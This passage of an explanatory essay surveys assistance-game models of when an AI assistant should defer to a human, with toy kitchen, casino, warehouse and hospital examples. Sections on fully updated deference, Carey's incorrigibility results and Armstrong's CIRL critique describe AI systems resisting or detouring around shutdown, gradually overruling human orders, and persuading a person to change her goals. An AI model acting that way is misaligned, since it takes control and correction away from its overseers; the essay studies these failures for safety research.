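An intended action is useful because it reflects the present moment, whereas a recorded choice can be years old. The robot can learn about the smell from the cook's decision to lift the pan only if she is at the stove and has noticed it. If the robot had asked her that morning when she would take the sauce off the heat, her answer would have reflected her general knowledge of sauces but nothing about this one. The casino adviser likewise has to learn players' intended actions just before they act, when they have already seen the lights.

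Asking for an intention can also change it. Spangher and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who know they are being observed tend to give the preferences they can put into words. A cook who has to announce her next move might therefore fall back on the recipe. If she sees the robot's recommendation first, she may just repeat it. In the workflow that Guo and colleagues treat as standard, the person makes a judgment before seeing the AI's.

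People may pay less attention if they know that the assistant will make the final choice. In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, the human's action becomes useless to the machine when her error rate rises from zero to 30 percent, so fairly ordinary carelessness could have this effect. She might also respond strategically. If the casino's players learned that the adviser always reversed their choices, some would start naming the machine they didn't want. The adviser would then send them to the one they did want, and they would again win 15 percent of the time.

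### Skill that never becomes a proposal

The method works best when a person makes one clear choice and the robot has time to intercept it. It works less well for a continuous task such as making mayonnaise, where a cook whisks constantly while adding oil in a thin stream and adjusts the flow as the mixture thickens. Her skill lies in how each small movement responds to the result of the last. At any instant she may intend to pour slightly less, but by the time the robot has registered this and decided what to do, the mixture has changed.

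The sequential version of the super-policy could represent this as a long series of tiny proposals, but the human would have to make one at every step, and the policy would have to allow for every possible history. With two actions, there are 8 possible combinations of her proposals and the policy's past actions at the second step and more than 500,000 at the tenth. Wang and colleagues made their longer simulations manageable by letting the policy use only her current proposal and the current observations. This discards the history, which may contain much of the information when someone is working by feel.

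An override also disrupts the human's later actions. If the robot adds more oil than the cook intended, she has to continue from a mixture she would never have produced, and her next movement may be a poor guide to what the mixture needs. In that situation the robot can learn to do the whole task itself or leave it all to her, but it gains little from intercepting one movement at a time.

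## Whether the human's contribution runs out over repeated rounds

An assistant that works with the same person for months can use what it learned in earlier rounds. If the cook's only advantage is knowing that she likes a thick sauce, the assistant has to learn this only once. But if she can also smell that today's oil has turned, the assistant will still need her, because it can't learn that from earlier rounds.

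### One secret, or a new one every round

Suppose an action is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, doing nothing is worth 0, and only the human knows which value the action has. If the assistant decides alone, the expected value is 0 whether or not it acts. If it defers to the human, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.5.

Now suppose they play 100 rounds. The sign could stay the same throughout, as it might if it depended on her tastes, or it could be new each round. The table shows their expected total.

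| | Never defers | Defers in the first round only | Defers in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign, assistant sees the rewards | 49.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed sign, assistant sees no rewards | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| New sign each round | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |

In the top row, an assistant that never defers can try the action once, for an average reward of 0, and then knows the sign for the other 99 rounds. Deferring therefore gains it 0.5 in the first round and nothing after that. If the assistant can't see rewards, the human's first answer is worth far more, but the assistant still needs only that one answer. When the sign is drawn anew each round, deferring gains 0.5 every time because past signs don't help predict the next one.

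This advantage shrinks if the assistant has a sensor of its own. Say the sensor reads each new sign correctly with probability q, which is at least one half. Acting only when the sensor shows a plus is worth ½q − ½(1 − q) = q − ½, so the gain from deferring is

$$\tfrac12-\left(q-\tfrac12\right)=1-q$$

The gain is 0.1 at q = 0.9 and 0.01 at q = 0.99. If the human is right only with probability h, the gain is h − q, which is positive only if she reads the situation better than the sensor does.

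Many facts last longer than one round but not forever. Rancid oil, for example, stays rancid until someone changes it. If the sign flips with probability 10 percent between rounds, her last answer is still right 90 percent of the time after one round, 82 percent after two and 76 percent after three. The gain from deferring again therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.18 to 0.24. If each question reduces the payoff, it may be best to ask only every few rounds.

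For a fixed goal, the total loss from the assistant's ignorance can be quite small. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, study helpers whose actions a person accepts when they are useful and can easily ignore otherwise. They prove that a simple, short-sighted helper loses no more than the entropy of the initial goal distribution, compared with one that knows everything. Eight equally likely recipes have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, so doubling the number of recipes raises the limit by only one bit. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a single well-chosen block can reveal the goal. However, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues show in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that finding the best possible plan for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result.

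### An assistant that gradually stops obeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) follow the fixed case over many rounds. In each round, both players see every option in a new set. The human orders the robot to take one, and the robot decides whether to obey. Her reward parameter θ never changes, so every order is further evidence about it.

If the human is perfectly rational, the best robot obeys every order. But once the robot has learned θ, it would choose equally good actions without her orders, so perfect obedience doesn't mean that she is still contributing anything.

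If the human sometimes errs, the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only optimal orders. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten options per round, each described by ten features. When the human was less reliable, the robot eventually gained more by overruling her, but it took longer to reach that gain because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

A robot built on this model would misinterpret a human who gets new private information each round. Suppose that leaving the pan on the heat is worth +1 in 90 percent of rounds and −1 in the rest, when the cook smells that something is wrong and says stop. Always leaving it on earns 0.8 on average, and obeying her earns 0.9. But the model doesn't include what she smells, and a cook who always wanted the pan on the heat and gave the wrong order 10 percent of the time would produce the same record. The robot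 would therefore treat her orders to stop as errors and leave the pan on, earning 0.8, and more rounds would only make it more confident.

Milli and colleagues examine a related mistake, in which the robot's model omits a feature the human cares about. This robot obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. A robot disobeys even in the first round if no θ it considers could make the human's order optimal. Milli and colleagues suggest treating first-round disobedience as a warning sign. A robot that picks the θ under which her orders are most likely should nearly always follow her first order, so if it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

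### The problem of fully updated deference

The fixed case also underlies a well-known objection to relying on uncertainty to keep an AI under control. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that even if an AI would accept shutdown because humans know something about its goal that it does not, the AI could do even better by learning the goal from them and then pursuing it without them.

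Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on the blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. That rules out blue and leaves the other two equally likely. If full success counts as 1, and people left to themselves would achieve, say, 0.7 by the AI's standard, its options are:

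- make red paperclips, yellow staples or half of each: 0.5
- accept shutdown and leave the matter to people: 0.7
- avoid shutdown, find out which theory is right, then act on it: 1

The last option gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off, which it would otherwise allow. The AI has this reason even before it has learned anything, because it can predict that it will learn.

The MIRI article considers several ways to keep the AI deferring to people and raises a problem with each. A designer could make the AI believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people. But the AI defers only if it expects people to pursue that goal fairly well, and in that case their behavior must reveal something about it. If people reveal nothing because they do things that are good under every remaining theory of the goal, the AI could probably find something even better under all of them. If some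 uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over it and behaves as though it had one fixed goal.

Designers could also make the AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that in the off-switch game this increases the robot's incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point makes it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that their result depends on the robot learning about the objective only from the human. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide what to do.

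Stuart Russell, one of the originators of assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI debated the objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell replied that an AI which starts with a broad range of theories will act cautiously and ask permission while it is uncertain. He said it could become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero, and that even a goal that was off by 0.1 percent would probably serve people better than what they could do unaided. Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have settled far from human values. With a perfect rule, he said, the AI would do what people want but still would not let them switch it off.

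The two therefore disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong goal that no evidence would correct. A robot whose model omits a feature, as in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, is a small example of how this could happen.

### Why fresh facts are a different case

The objection applies to the top two rows of the table, where the human's secret stays the same, but not to the bottom row. There, an assistant could know everything about her values and still lose 0.5 per round by ignoring her, because it can't infer the next sign from past observations.

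This gives her a lasting role only while she can observe something the assistant can't. The MIRI article is about AIs that are very good at working out the state of the world. In the example, that means q is close to 1 and her advantage is close to zero. Her role may also be limited to providing information. If the assistant can see her intended action, it can use what she knows and still make the decision itself.

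Fresh facts also do not help if the assistant has learned the wrong goal. If it wrongly concluded that the cook wants dinner as early as possible, it would ask her whether the pan is hot enough but not whether the oil smells right.

### The online assistance game

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the human gets fresh information each round, because θ changes and only the human sees it. They describe θ as a preference, but the mathematics doesn't require this, so θ could equally be the condition of today's oil.

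They measure success by assistance regret. Let π_H be a rule that gives the human's action for each state, and π_A a rule that gives the assistant's response to each of her actions. For a chosen fraction α, the regret after T rounds is

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players actually earned. That pair still uses the human's signal every round, so low regret doesn't mean the assistant has learned to do without her.

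For example, suppose there are six equally common kinds of evening. The cook has two buttons, and the robot can make three dishes. Stew suits evenings 1, 2 and 3, pie suits 4, 5 and 6, and soup suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. A suitable dinner is worth 1. The best plan assigns one button to stew and the other to pie, and it earns 600 over 600 evenings. A planner who picked the dishes one at a time would start with soup, which suits the most evenings, and then add one of the others. This plan covers five of the six kinds of evening and earns 500.

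Picking one dish at a time is quick, and it is never too far from the best plan. With k buttons that serve only as signals, each new pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks, the gap is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k$$

of the best total. This is 25 percent for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as k grows. What remains is 1 − 1/e, the 63 percent limit on what an efficient method can guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the limit applies to their game by showing that it contains the problem of covering as many items as possible with k sets, for which computer scientists already knew the limit.

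They therefore set α to 1 − 1/e. The standard in the dinner example is then 379, and the planner who earned 500 has a regret of −121 despite missing a sixth of the possible reward. The limit reflects how hard it is to compute a plan in the worst case, not how much the cook's knowledge is worth. In a game this small, anyone can find the best plan by checking every combination.

### How fast the two can learn

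The learning rates depend on how often the human changes the plan she computes for both players. The assistant does not see this plan, and each change makes some of what it has learned from rewards useless.

The method therefore keeps the number of changes to about the square root of T. An assistant that has to keep up with p successive plans loses about √(Tp), which explains the rate without a codebook:

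$$\sqrt{T\times\sqrt{T}}=T^{3/4}$$

A codebook lowers the loss to about √T because the human can use a short series of actions to tell the assistant each new plan, so the assistant doesn't have to relearn by trial and error.

The results also assume that the players' actions do not affect the hidden states. If an opponent could choose each state after watching the earlier rounds, learning would fail even in a simple guessing game with three states and two signals. The opponent could hold the players to a success rate of one half, while the best fixed pair of rules would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The guarantees also do not cover cases where the states depend on past actions but no opponent chooses them, such as when a cook tires of whatever the robot served last week.

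The assistant in this game sees the reward after every round. In the game with a new sign each round, suppose the human can press a left or a right button, but she and the assistant have not agreed what the buttons mean. The assistant can act once after she presses left and learn from the reward what left means. It then gains 0.5 per round from her signals. An assistant that sees no rewards could watch thousands of presses without learning what the buttons mean, because she would press each button half the time whichever meaning she had in mind.

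Many real assistants get little of this feedback. A kitchen robot can't taste the dinner, and a coding assistant may never find out whether the program did what its user hoped. They can often rely on ordinary language instead, because its words already have meanings, but this doesn't help with a signal the person can't explain.

### When the machine knows the situation

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens when the assistant also has private information. Tong studies such a game, in which the human knows only her values and the machine knows the situation. The warehouse example shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine, and the table lists what can happen when the robot grabs the item from the high shelf.

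| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 70% |
| The robot drops the item | −700 | 0 | 20% |
| Normal pick, shelf unstable later | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 15% | 0 |
| Pick 30 percent faster | +500 | 80% | 0 |
| **Average value** | | **+430** | **−840** |

The operator knows the values, and the robot knows which column of chances applies. With a 30 percent chance of a bad bracket, she expects the grab to be worth +49 and would approve it, so the robot doesn't spend 100 on asking her.

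Requests become useful if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot makes them only when the bracket is bad. The robot assigns a 50 percent probability to the operator having the values in the table. If she doesn't, she would want the grab to go ahead even with a bad bracket. Each request is therefore worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since the bracket is bad 30 percent of the time, the arrangement gains 0.3 × 320 = 96 per round.

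The robot should ask as long as it gives these values a probability above 100/840, or about 12 percent. The rate of bad brackets doesn't affect this decision, because the robot asks only when it has found one. At a rate of 1 percent, the arrangement would gain only 3.2 per round, but each request would be worth just as much. An operator who ignores the meaning of a request steps in only if the rate of bad brackets exceeds her threshold of 34 percent.

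Unnecessary requests reduce the gain. If the robot also asks about a share x of the sound brackets, and an operator with the values in the table still stops every grab it asks about, the gain is

$$96-220.5\,x$$

because each unnecessary request costs 100 and may also stop a good grab. The gain disappears when x reaches about 44 percent. If the robot asks every time, a request tells her nothing, so she goes back to approving the grab, and the pair loses 100 per round compared with never asking. Tong recommends interfaces that make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative.

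### What repetition changes in the warehouse

In Tong's repeated game, both secrets, the operator's values and the risk the robot has detected, stay fixed, so an operator who ignores the meaning of requests can still learn from accidents. With the chances in the table, one grab with a bad bracket is enough to make her step in the next time the robot asks. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the bracket is bad. Even the mildest outcome a bad bracket can produce, a normal pick with later instability, raises her estimated probability that it is bad from 30 to 46 percent.

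Less obvious evidence takes longer. Suppose that a grab either goes well, which is worth 1,700, or causes an accident, which is worth −11,000. Accidents follow 10 percent of grabs with a sound bracket and 20 percent with a bad one, so the averages are still +430 and −840. Tong proves that the expected number of grabs before she is willing to step in lies between two limits:

$$\frac{L}{\eta}\le E[\tau]\le\frac{L+M}{\eta}$$

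Here L is the distance between her belief and her threshold, η is the average evidence from one grab, and M is the most evidence that one grab can give, all measured in log-odds. In this case L is 0.178, η is 0.044 and M is 0.693, so the average number of grabs she needs is between 4 and 20, and each grab has an expected loss of 840.

The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to approve the grab. Tong considers an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round on. The robot loses 100 by asking and the first grab still goes ahead, but afterwards she knows that the bracket is bad. If each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before, asking every time is better than never asking if the robot assigns the values in the table a probability above about 13 percent. Asking early is worthwhile when she would learn slowly from accidents. With the original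 chances, however, the first grab would persuade her anyway, so the first request would lose 100 for no benefit.

Once the operator has stopped a grab, the robot knows her values too, and neither player has anything left to tell the other. But the robot keeps asking, and losing 100 each round, because the rules allow it only to act or to ask. If it could cancel the grab itself, it would avoid that loss and no longer need her. It still wouldn't need her if every shelf had a different bracket, because it would inspect each one and already know how she felt about falling stacks. She would have something to contribute if her values changed, or if she could see something from the floor that the robot's sensors missed, such as a colleague about to step into the aisle.

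## What the models represent and what they leave out

The models so far each give the human a different kind of knowledge, such as facts the assistant can't see, experience from trying things, or good timing. A game theorist could argue that none of these needs its own model. In the standard theory of games with private information, anything that makes a person act differently can be part of her "type", a hidden variable that she knows and the other players can only assign probabilities to. If so, assistance games need only a rich enough θ.

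### Everything about a person as a type

The theory comes from *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1967), which starts from an apparent infinite regress. If two firms don't know each other's costs, each has to guess the other's costs, then the other's guess about its own costs, then the other's guess about that guess, and so on. Harsanyi's solution was to imagine that each player gets a randomly drawn type before the game starts, which fixes her payoffs and her beliefs about the others. Each player sees her own type, and everyone knows the probabilities behind the draw, so nobody has to write out the guesses about guesses.

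Players in a game may not know what outcome their actions will produce, how much someone values an outcome, or which actions someone has available. Harsanyi reduces all three to uncertainty about payoffs. The first two are simple, because the payoff of an action is the value of its outcome. For the third, an action that a player doesn't have is equivalent to one so bad for her that she would never choose it. For example, if the other player doesn't know whether a cook can whisk, we can include whisking among the cook's possible actions either way and set its payoff to −1,000 if she can't. A cook who can't whisk will then never choose to, which is all that matters to the other player.

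A type can include a player's "physical, social, and psychological attributes", in Harsanyi's phrase. It can even include her mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, for example, represents an irrational human as someone with a randomly drawn utility function. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008) proves that there is a universal collection of types that contains every possible sequence of beliefs about beliefs.

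### Rewriting an observation as a preference

In the File Deletion Game, the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. We can keep the numbers but change the story, so that both kinds of code work on every computer and she has one of two equally likely tastes.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the old style | +3 | −5 |
| She likes the new style | −1 | +5 |

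Her private knowledge is now a preference rather than a fact about the world, but the best plan is still to run legacy code without asking and wait when the code is modern. That plan still earns 1.75.

The same rewriting works in any one-round game of this kind. Let oᴴ and oᴬ be what the human and the assistant observe, and let v be the average value of the action once we know both observations. Let α be 1 if the pair's plan leads to the action and 0 if it doesn't. If not acting is always worth 0, the plan earns

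$$\sum_{o^H,\,o^A}\Pr(o^H,o^A)\;\alpha(o^H,o^A)\;v(o^H,o^A)$$

The formula doesn't depend on why v changes with oᴴ. Her observation might be a smell that indicates bad oil, or a craving. If two games have the same probabilities and the same v, every plan has the same payoff in both, so we can't distinguish them by calculating the best plan. Garber and colleagues therefore treat both preferences and facts as observations, which game theorists usually call types.

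A person's choices may not reveal which part of her behavior comes from her beliefs and which from her tastes. Suppose a cook refuses to fry with a certain oil. She may think it is rancid with probability 0.4 and value the dinner at −10 if it is and +5 if it isn't, for an average of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. Or she may put the probability at 0.8 and value the dinner at −5 if the oil is rancid and +15 if it isn't, for an average of 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1. Savage's decision theory can separate beliefs from tastes only by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* drops this assumption, and its robot learns a single utility function that combines beliefs and tastes.

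However, the two stories are equivalent only while the game stays the same. Letting the robot open a fresh bottle of oil would save a dinner that rancid oil would have spoiled, but it wouldn't help a cook who no longer likes fried food. A chemical sensor would also help only in the first case. A designer deciding what the robot should be able to sense or do therefore needs to know which story is true. The rewriting also fails in CIRL for anything the cook learns halfway through the meal.

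### The price of a complete list of types

Someone has to write down the list of types, and the universal collection is far too large to use. *Data as Commodity* (2025), which studies how to price information, calls the universal collection the correct general answer but "useless for computation". Suppose two players are uncertain about one yes-or-no fact, and round every probability to a tenth. There are 11 possible beliefs about the fact. A second-level belief gives a probability to each of the 22 combinations of the fact and the other player's belief, so there are more than 44 million possible second-level beliefs. A third-level belief is a distribution over those second-level beliefs.

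In practice, researchers choose a small set of types or a convenient formula for them. The proof that types can represent any beliefs applies to the universal collection of types, so a smaller model may leave out what a skilled person knows.

### A sign that the machine has no variable for

Suppose a machine on a hospital ward monitors heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen. A nurse walks past a patient whose readings are all normal, notices something about his color and the way he is lying, and calls a doctor, though she can't say exactly what she saw. Of every 100 patients with normal readings, 5 become dangerously ill. She calls a doctor for 8 of the 100, including 4 of those 5, so half of the patients she calls about become dangerously ill.

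If the machine's model does not represent what she saw, the machine can ignore the best evidence available without making any error in its calculation. It learns nothing from her call beyond the readings, so it still puts the risk at 5 percent. In the terms of Garber and colleagues, the model treats her observations as redundant, so it has an optimal plan in which the machine never waits for her.

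One reply is that the model only has to work as if it described the nurse. The designer can add a hidden variable for "whatever the nurse reacts to" and estimate from past cases how it relates to her calls and to the patients' outcomes. The machine can then raise its estimate of a patient's risk to 50 percent when she calls, even if the model doesn't specify whether she noticed his skin or his breathing. The casino adviser used players' inclinations in much the same way. But the designer needs a record of past cases and has to suspect that the nurse is reacting to something the model leaves out. The estimated relationships may also no longer hold with a new nurse or a different kind of patient.

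Harsanyi assumes that this last problem doesn't arise. In his theory, "call a doctor if the patient has that look" is a strategy, and the list of strategies includes every strategy that any player finds conceivable. Harsanyi writes that we can assume everyone knows the list, because a player who doubts that a strategy is available can give it a very low payoff. But a machine cannot assign any payoff to a strategy it has never considered.

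Game theorists model this separately, as unawareness. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), players can have different pictures of the same game, some more detailed than others. The nurse's picture would include the sign that is missing from the machine's. Players can discover something new during play and then start the next game with a more detailed picture. The paper represents a series of such discoveries as a "supergame" that moves from one game to another.

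This fits the nurse's situation better than a type does, but the machine can't use it to decide when to wait for her. *Self-confirming Games* (2017), an earlier paper with the same construction, points out that the players cannot be aware of the larger game. The strategies in that game only summarize the modeler's beliefs about how they will play. The machine therefore can't use the game to calculate the value of consulting someone who may notice things the machine has no concept of. The modeler also has to know the most detailed picture to write the game down.

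### Different starting beliefs

The nurse's estimate of how often that look means trouble comes from years on this ward, while the machine's may come from another hospital's records. In Garber and colleagues' game, as in most of Harsanyi's paper, all players start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who share a prior cannot keep disagreeing about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge, but a nurse and a machine with different priors can.

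Suppose the machine plans to send the patient home, which is worth +1 if he stays well and −4 if he becomes ill, while keeping him is worth 0. The machine estimates a 5 percent risk of illness, so it values sending him home at 0.75 on average. The nurse estimates a 50 percent risk, which makes the average −1.5. They have the same goal for the patient, but by the machine's estimate, 0.75 is lost whenever she stops it. To find an optimal policy pair, we would first have to decide whose probabilities to use.

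Harsanyi also extends the theory to players whose beliefs don't come from a common prior, and Garber and colleagues suggest studying their game with different priors. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a problem arises when an assistant learns only a person's tastes and combines them with its own beliefs, because the two then have different utilities for the same act even though their tastes agree. The paper proposes treating the person and the assistant as members of a coalition, but leaves this for future work.

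### Actions that are missing from the list

An assistant learns from what a person does partly by considering what the person could have done instead. Suppose it assumes that a nurse worries about 10 percent of her patients, and that she calls a doctor 90 percent of the time when she is worried and 5 percent of the time when she isn't. If she doesn't call about a patient, the assistant lowers the probability that she is worried about him to about 1 percent. But he may be the patient who worries her most, and she may have moved him to the bed opposite her desk so that she can watch him. If the assistant's list of possible actions doesn't include moving a patient, it takes into account only that she didn't call, and wrongly infers that she isn't worried about him.

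*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person has. In the most extreme case, a robot mistakes her feedback for the worst she could have given and learns the opposite of what she wants. The paper also finds that some kinds of error do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure of the options may be able to favor the less harmful kinds.

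A list of actions can also be too coarse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that treats a better and a worse action as the same one and always carries out the worse version. Suppose a cook folds egg whites into a batter while her robot recognizes only "mixing", which it does by stirring. Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which a robot obeys for a trial period and then acts by itself only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. The cook's robot would pass this trial perfectly, since she always "mixes". It would then ruin every soufflé, because its model leaves out the difference between folding and stirring, in which her skill lies.

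Designers can also learn a model of the human from data, and *AssistanceZero* does so with recorded building sessions. Such a model can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down and doesn't require a formula for the human's errors, but it cannot learn a difference that the recordings leave out. The assistant also has to track its uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility function from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human, while robots that kept even a rough probability distribution sometimes did.

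### Preferences that do not rank everything

The nurse may have to decide whether to keep a patient sedated, which is more comfortable for him, or wake him, which speeds his recovery. She may have no fixed view of how much comfort a faster recovery is worth. The same paper represents such a person with two utility functions. If she has to choose anyway, she combines them using a weight that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. Her probability of choosing option x over option y is then approximately

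$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right)$$

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages on the two scales, t is her average weight on the first, and τ measures how much the weight varies. Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

Suppose that sedation is worth 6 for comfort and 2 for recovery, while waking him is worth 2 for comfort and 5 for recovery. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, she chooses sedation 76 percent of the time. If sedation were instead better by 4 on one scale and by 3 on the other, she would choose it practically every time. She sometimes reverses her choice when the two scales conflict, but almost never when they agree. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversals as errors. If it is also certain what that function is, it will never defer to her, just as it would never defer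 to any other human who errs.

The proposed remedy lets the human answer that she cannot compare the options, and gives every option a value on each of the two scales. Deferring to a rational human is then never "dominated", meaning that no other choice is better on both scales.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original off-switch game. Suppose the current plan is to wake the patient, which scores (2, 5), and the robot is considering sedation, which scores (6, 2). In the paper's model, the nurse allows a change only if it scores higher on both scales, so the patient is woken if the robot defers and sedated if it acts without asking. Neither outcome is better on both scales, so the theory permits the robot to defer but doesn't require it. The paper acknowledges that the robot remains undecided in such cases. Two utility functions are also harder to learn than one, although the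 paper predicts that the added uncertainty will make the robot defer more often.

A cook may also choose between two sauces at random because she can't taste the difference, though she might have a single clear preference that a better palate would reveal. The paper models this separately, as a limit on how small a difference she can detect. An assistant could help her by finding a better way to compare the sauces, but a better comparison wouldn't help the nurse, who already knows what each option would do.

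### Plans that nobody agreed on

Every optimal policy pair depends on an agreement made before play begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a real assistant would have to handle coordination problems, but they defer the case where several pairs are equally good.

People who work together often follow unstated conventions. Nurses on one ward may silence an alarm when it is false and let it ring when they need help, while nurses on another may silence it once they have seen that the problem is real. Suppose half the alarms are real, and the machine scores 1 for the right response and −1 for the wrong one. A machine that interprets the nurses' signals by their ward's convention scores 1 per alarm. One that uses the opposite convention scores −1, and one that treats both conventions as equally likely averages 0, the same as it would with no signal.

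A new nurse would learn the convention by working there. A machine could learn it too if it saw how the alarms turned out, but it would make mistakes along the way. A designer can avoid this problem by planning for a human who follows her own judgment, like the one in Garber and colleagues who ignores the assistant's signals. The human and the machine then lose whatever they could have gained from a shared convention.

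### A human who does not know her own values

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ, and therefore her own values, and that she is either perfectly rational or makes errors of one specific kind. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong argues that both assumptions are false, and that they matter most when an assistant can change what she wants.

Suppose a cook will want a braise if a robot leaves her alone, but the robot can talk her into wanting noodles. It can make a good braise 60 percent of the time and good noodles every time. No reward parameter θ in CIRL describes this cook, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions, not on what the robot told her earlier. A designer could allow rewards that depend on the whole history, such as "noodles if the robot persuaded her, a braise otherwise". The robot could then treat her as a rational person who had this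 compound goal all along.

If a good dinner is worth 1, the robot expects 0.6 from leaving her alone and 1 from persuading her, so it persuades her. In practice the robot is choosing her goal for her, although formally it is only learning it. Its decision also depends on an arbitrary scale. If a good braise counted as 2, leaving her alone would be worth 1.2 and the robot would not interfere. The robot cannot infer the right scale from her behavior, because she would cook the braise the same way under either. It could instead treat the persuaded cook as irrational, but it would need an assumption from its designers to do so, because reward and competence are ambiguous.

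One reader of the article suggested adding a state of the human's mind that the robot cannot see but can affect. Talking her into noodles would then change her state of mind without changing θ, and the robot would gain nothing by it. This improves the model, but the designer still has to decide which changes count as manipulation, since a cook who tries noodles and discovers that she likes them has changed too. Another reader considered the problem fairly minor, arguing that we can hardly expect an AI to work out what a person wants if she can't, and that it isn't clear any other approach does better. Armstrong replied that the problem is fundamental.

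### An assistant with an error in its model

Carey's main result concerns a mistake in the assistant's reward function. In the example, a human gives orders and the assistant decides whether to follow them. A safe route is worth 1. A risky route is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values are equally likely. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the assistant believe the risky route is worth 2 or 54.

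An assistant with the error always takes the risky route, whatever the human says and however much it learns about θ. In 5 percent of all cases this leads to a payoff of −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever she does. Carey then adds a shutdown command that the human can give partway along the risky route.

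| How the assistant treats the shutdown command | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey | Below 0 |
| It has to obey | 0.9 |
| It has to obey, but can take a detour around the point where the command works | Below 0 |
| It has to obey, and also receives a large reward for shutting down | 0 |

In the second row, she orders the safe route and then shuts down any assistant that takes the risky one. In the last row, the assistant shuts down whether or not it has the error, so it never does anything useful. Carey also tries giving the assistant a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would otherwise expect. This works if the detour is slightly worse for the assistant and fails if it is slightly better.

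The example doesn't contradict the earlier theorems about deference, because they assume that the assistant reasons from a correct model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes that deference depends on how well calibrated the assistant is. The same difficulty arises with practical knowledge. If the assistant's model rules out any link between the nurse's calls and her patients' health, no number of correct calls will lead it to infer one.

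One answer is to give the assistant such broad uncertainty that it never rules out the truth. Carey replies that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with so many possibilities. Carey instead proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks CIRL could probably accommodate such a design.

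*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also separates shutdown from the task, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The paper's robot compares options by their value for the task only if they comply equally well with that instruction. The designer can build this priority in, so the robot doesn't have to learn it. A fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough. With a bonus of 10 and tasks worth 4 each, the robot would obey if shutdown meant giving up two tasks but not three.

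Both proposals are meant to keep a person in control even if the assistant is wrong about what she wants. But like Nayebi's scheme, they do not specify when her judgment would improve the decision.

### The models side by side

The models make different assumptions about what the human knows, but nearly all of them keep some part of the utility oracle. In the super-policy, whoever measures the results takes over the oracle's role.

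| Model | What the human knows | What she can tell the assistant | What the assistant observes | Where an oracle assumption remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | θ and the full state | Whatever her actions reveal | The full state and her actions | She knows θ from the start |
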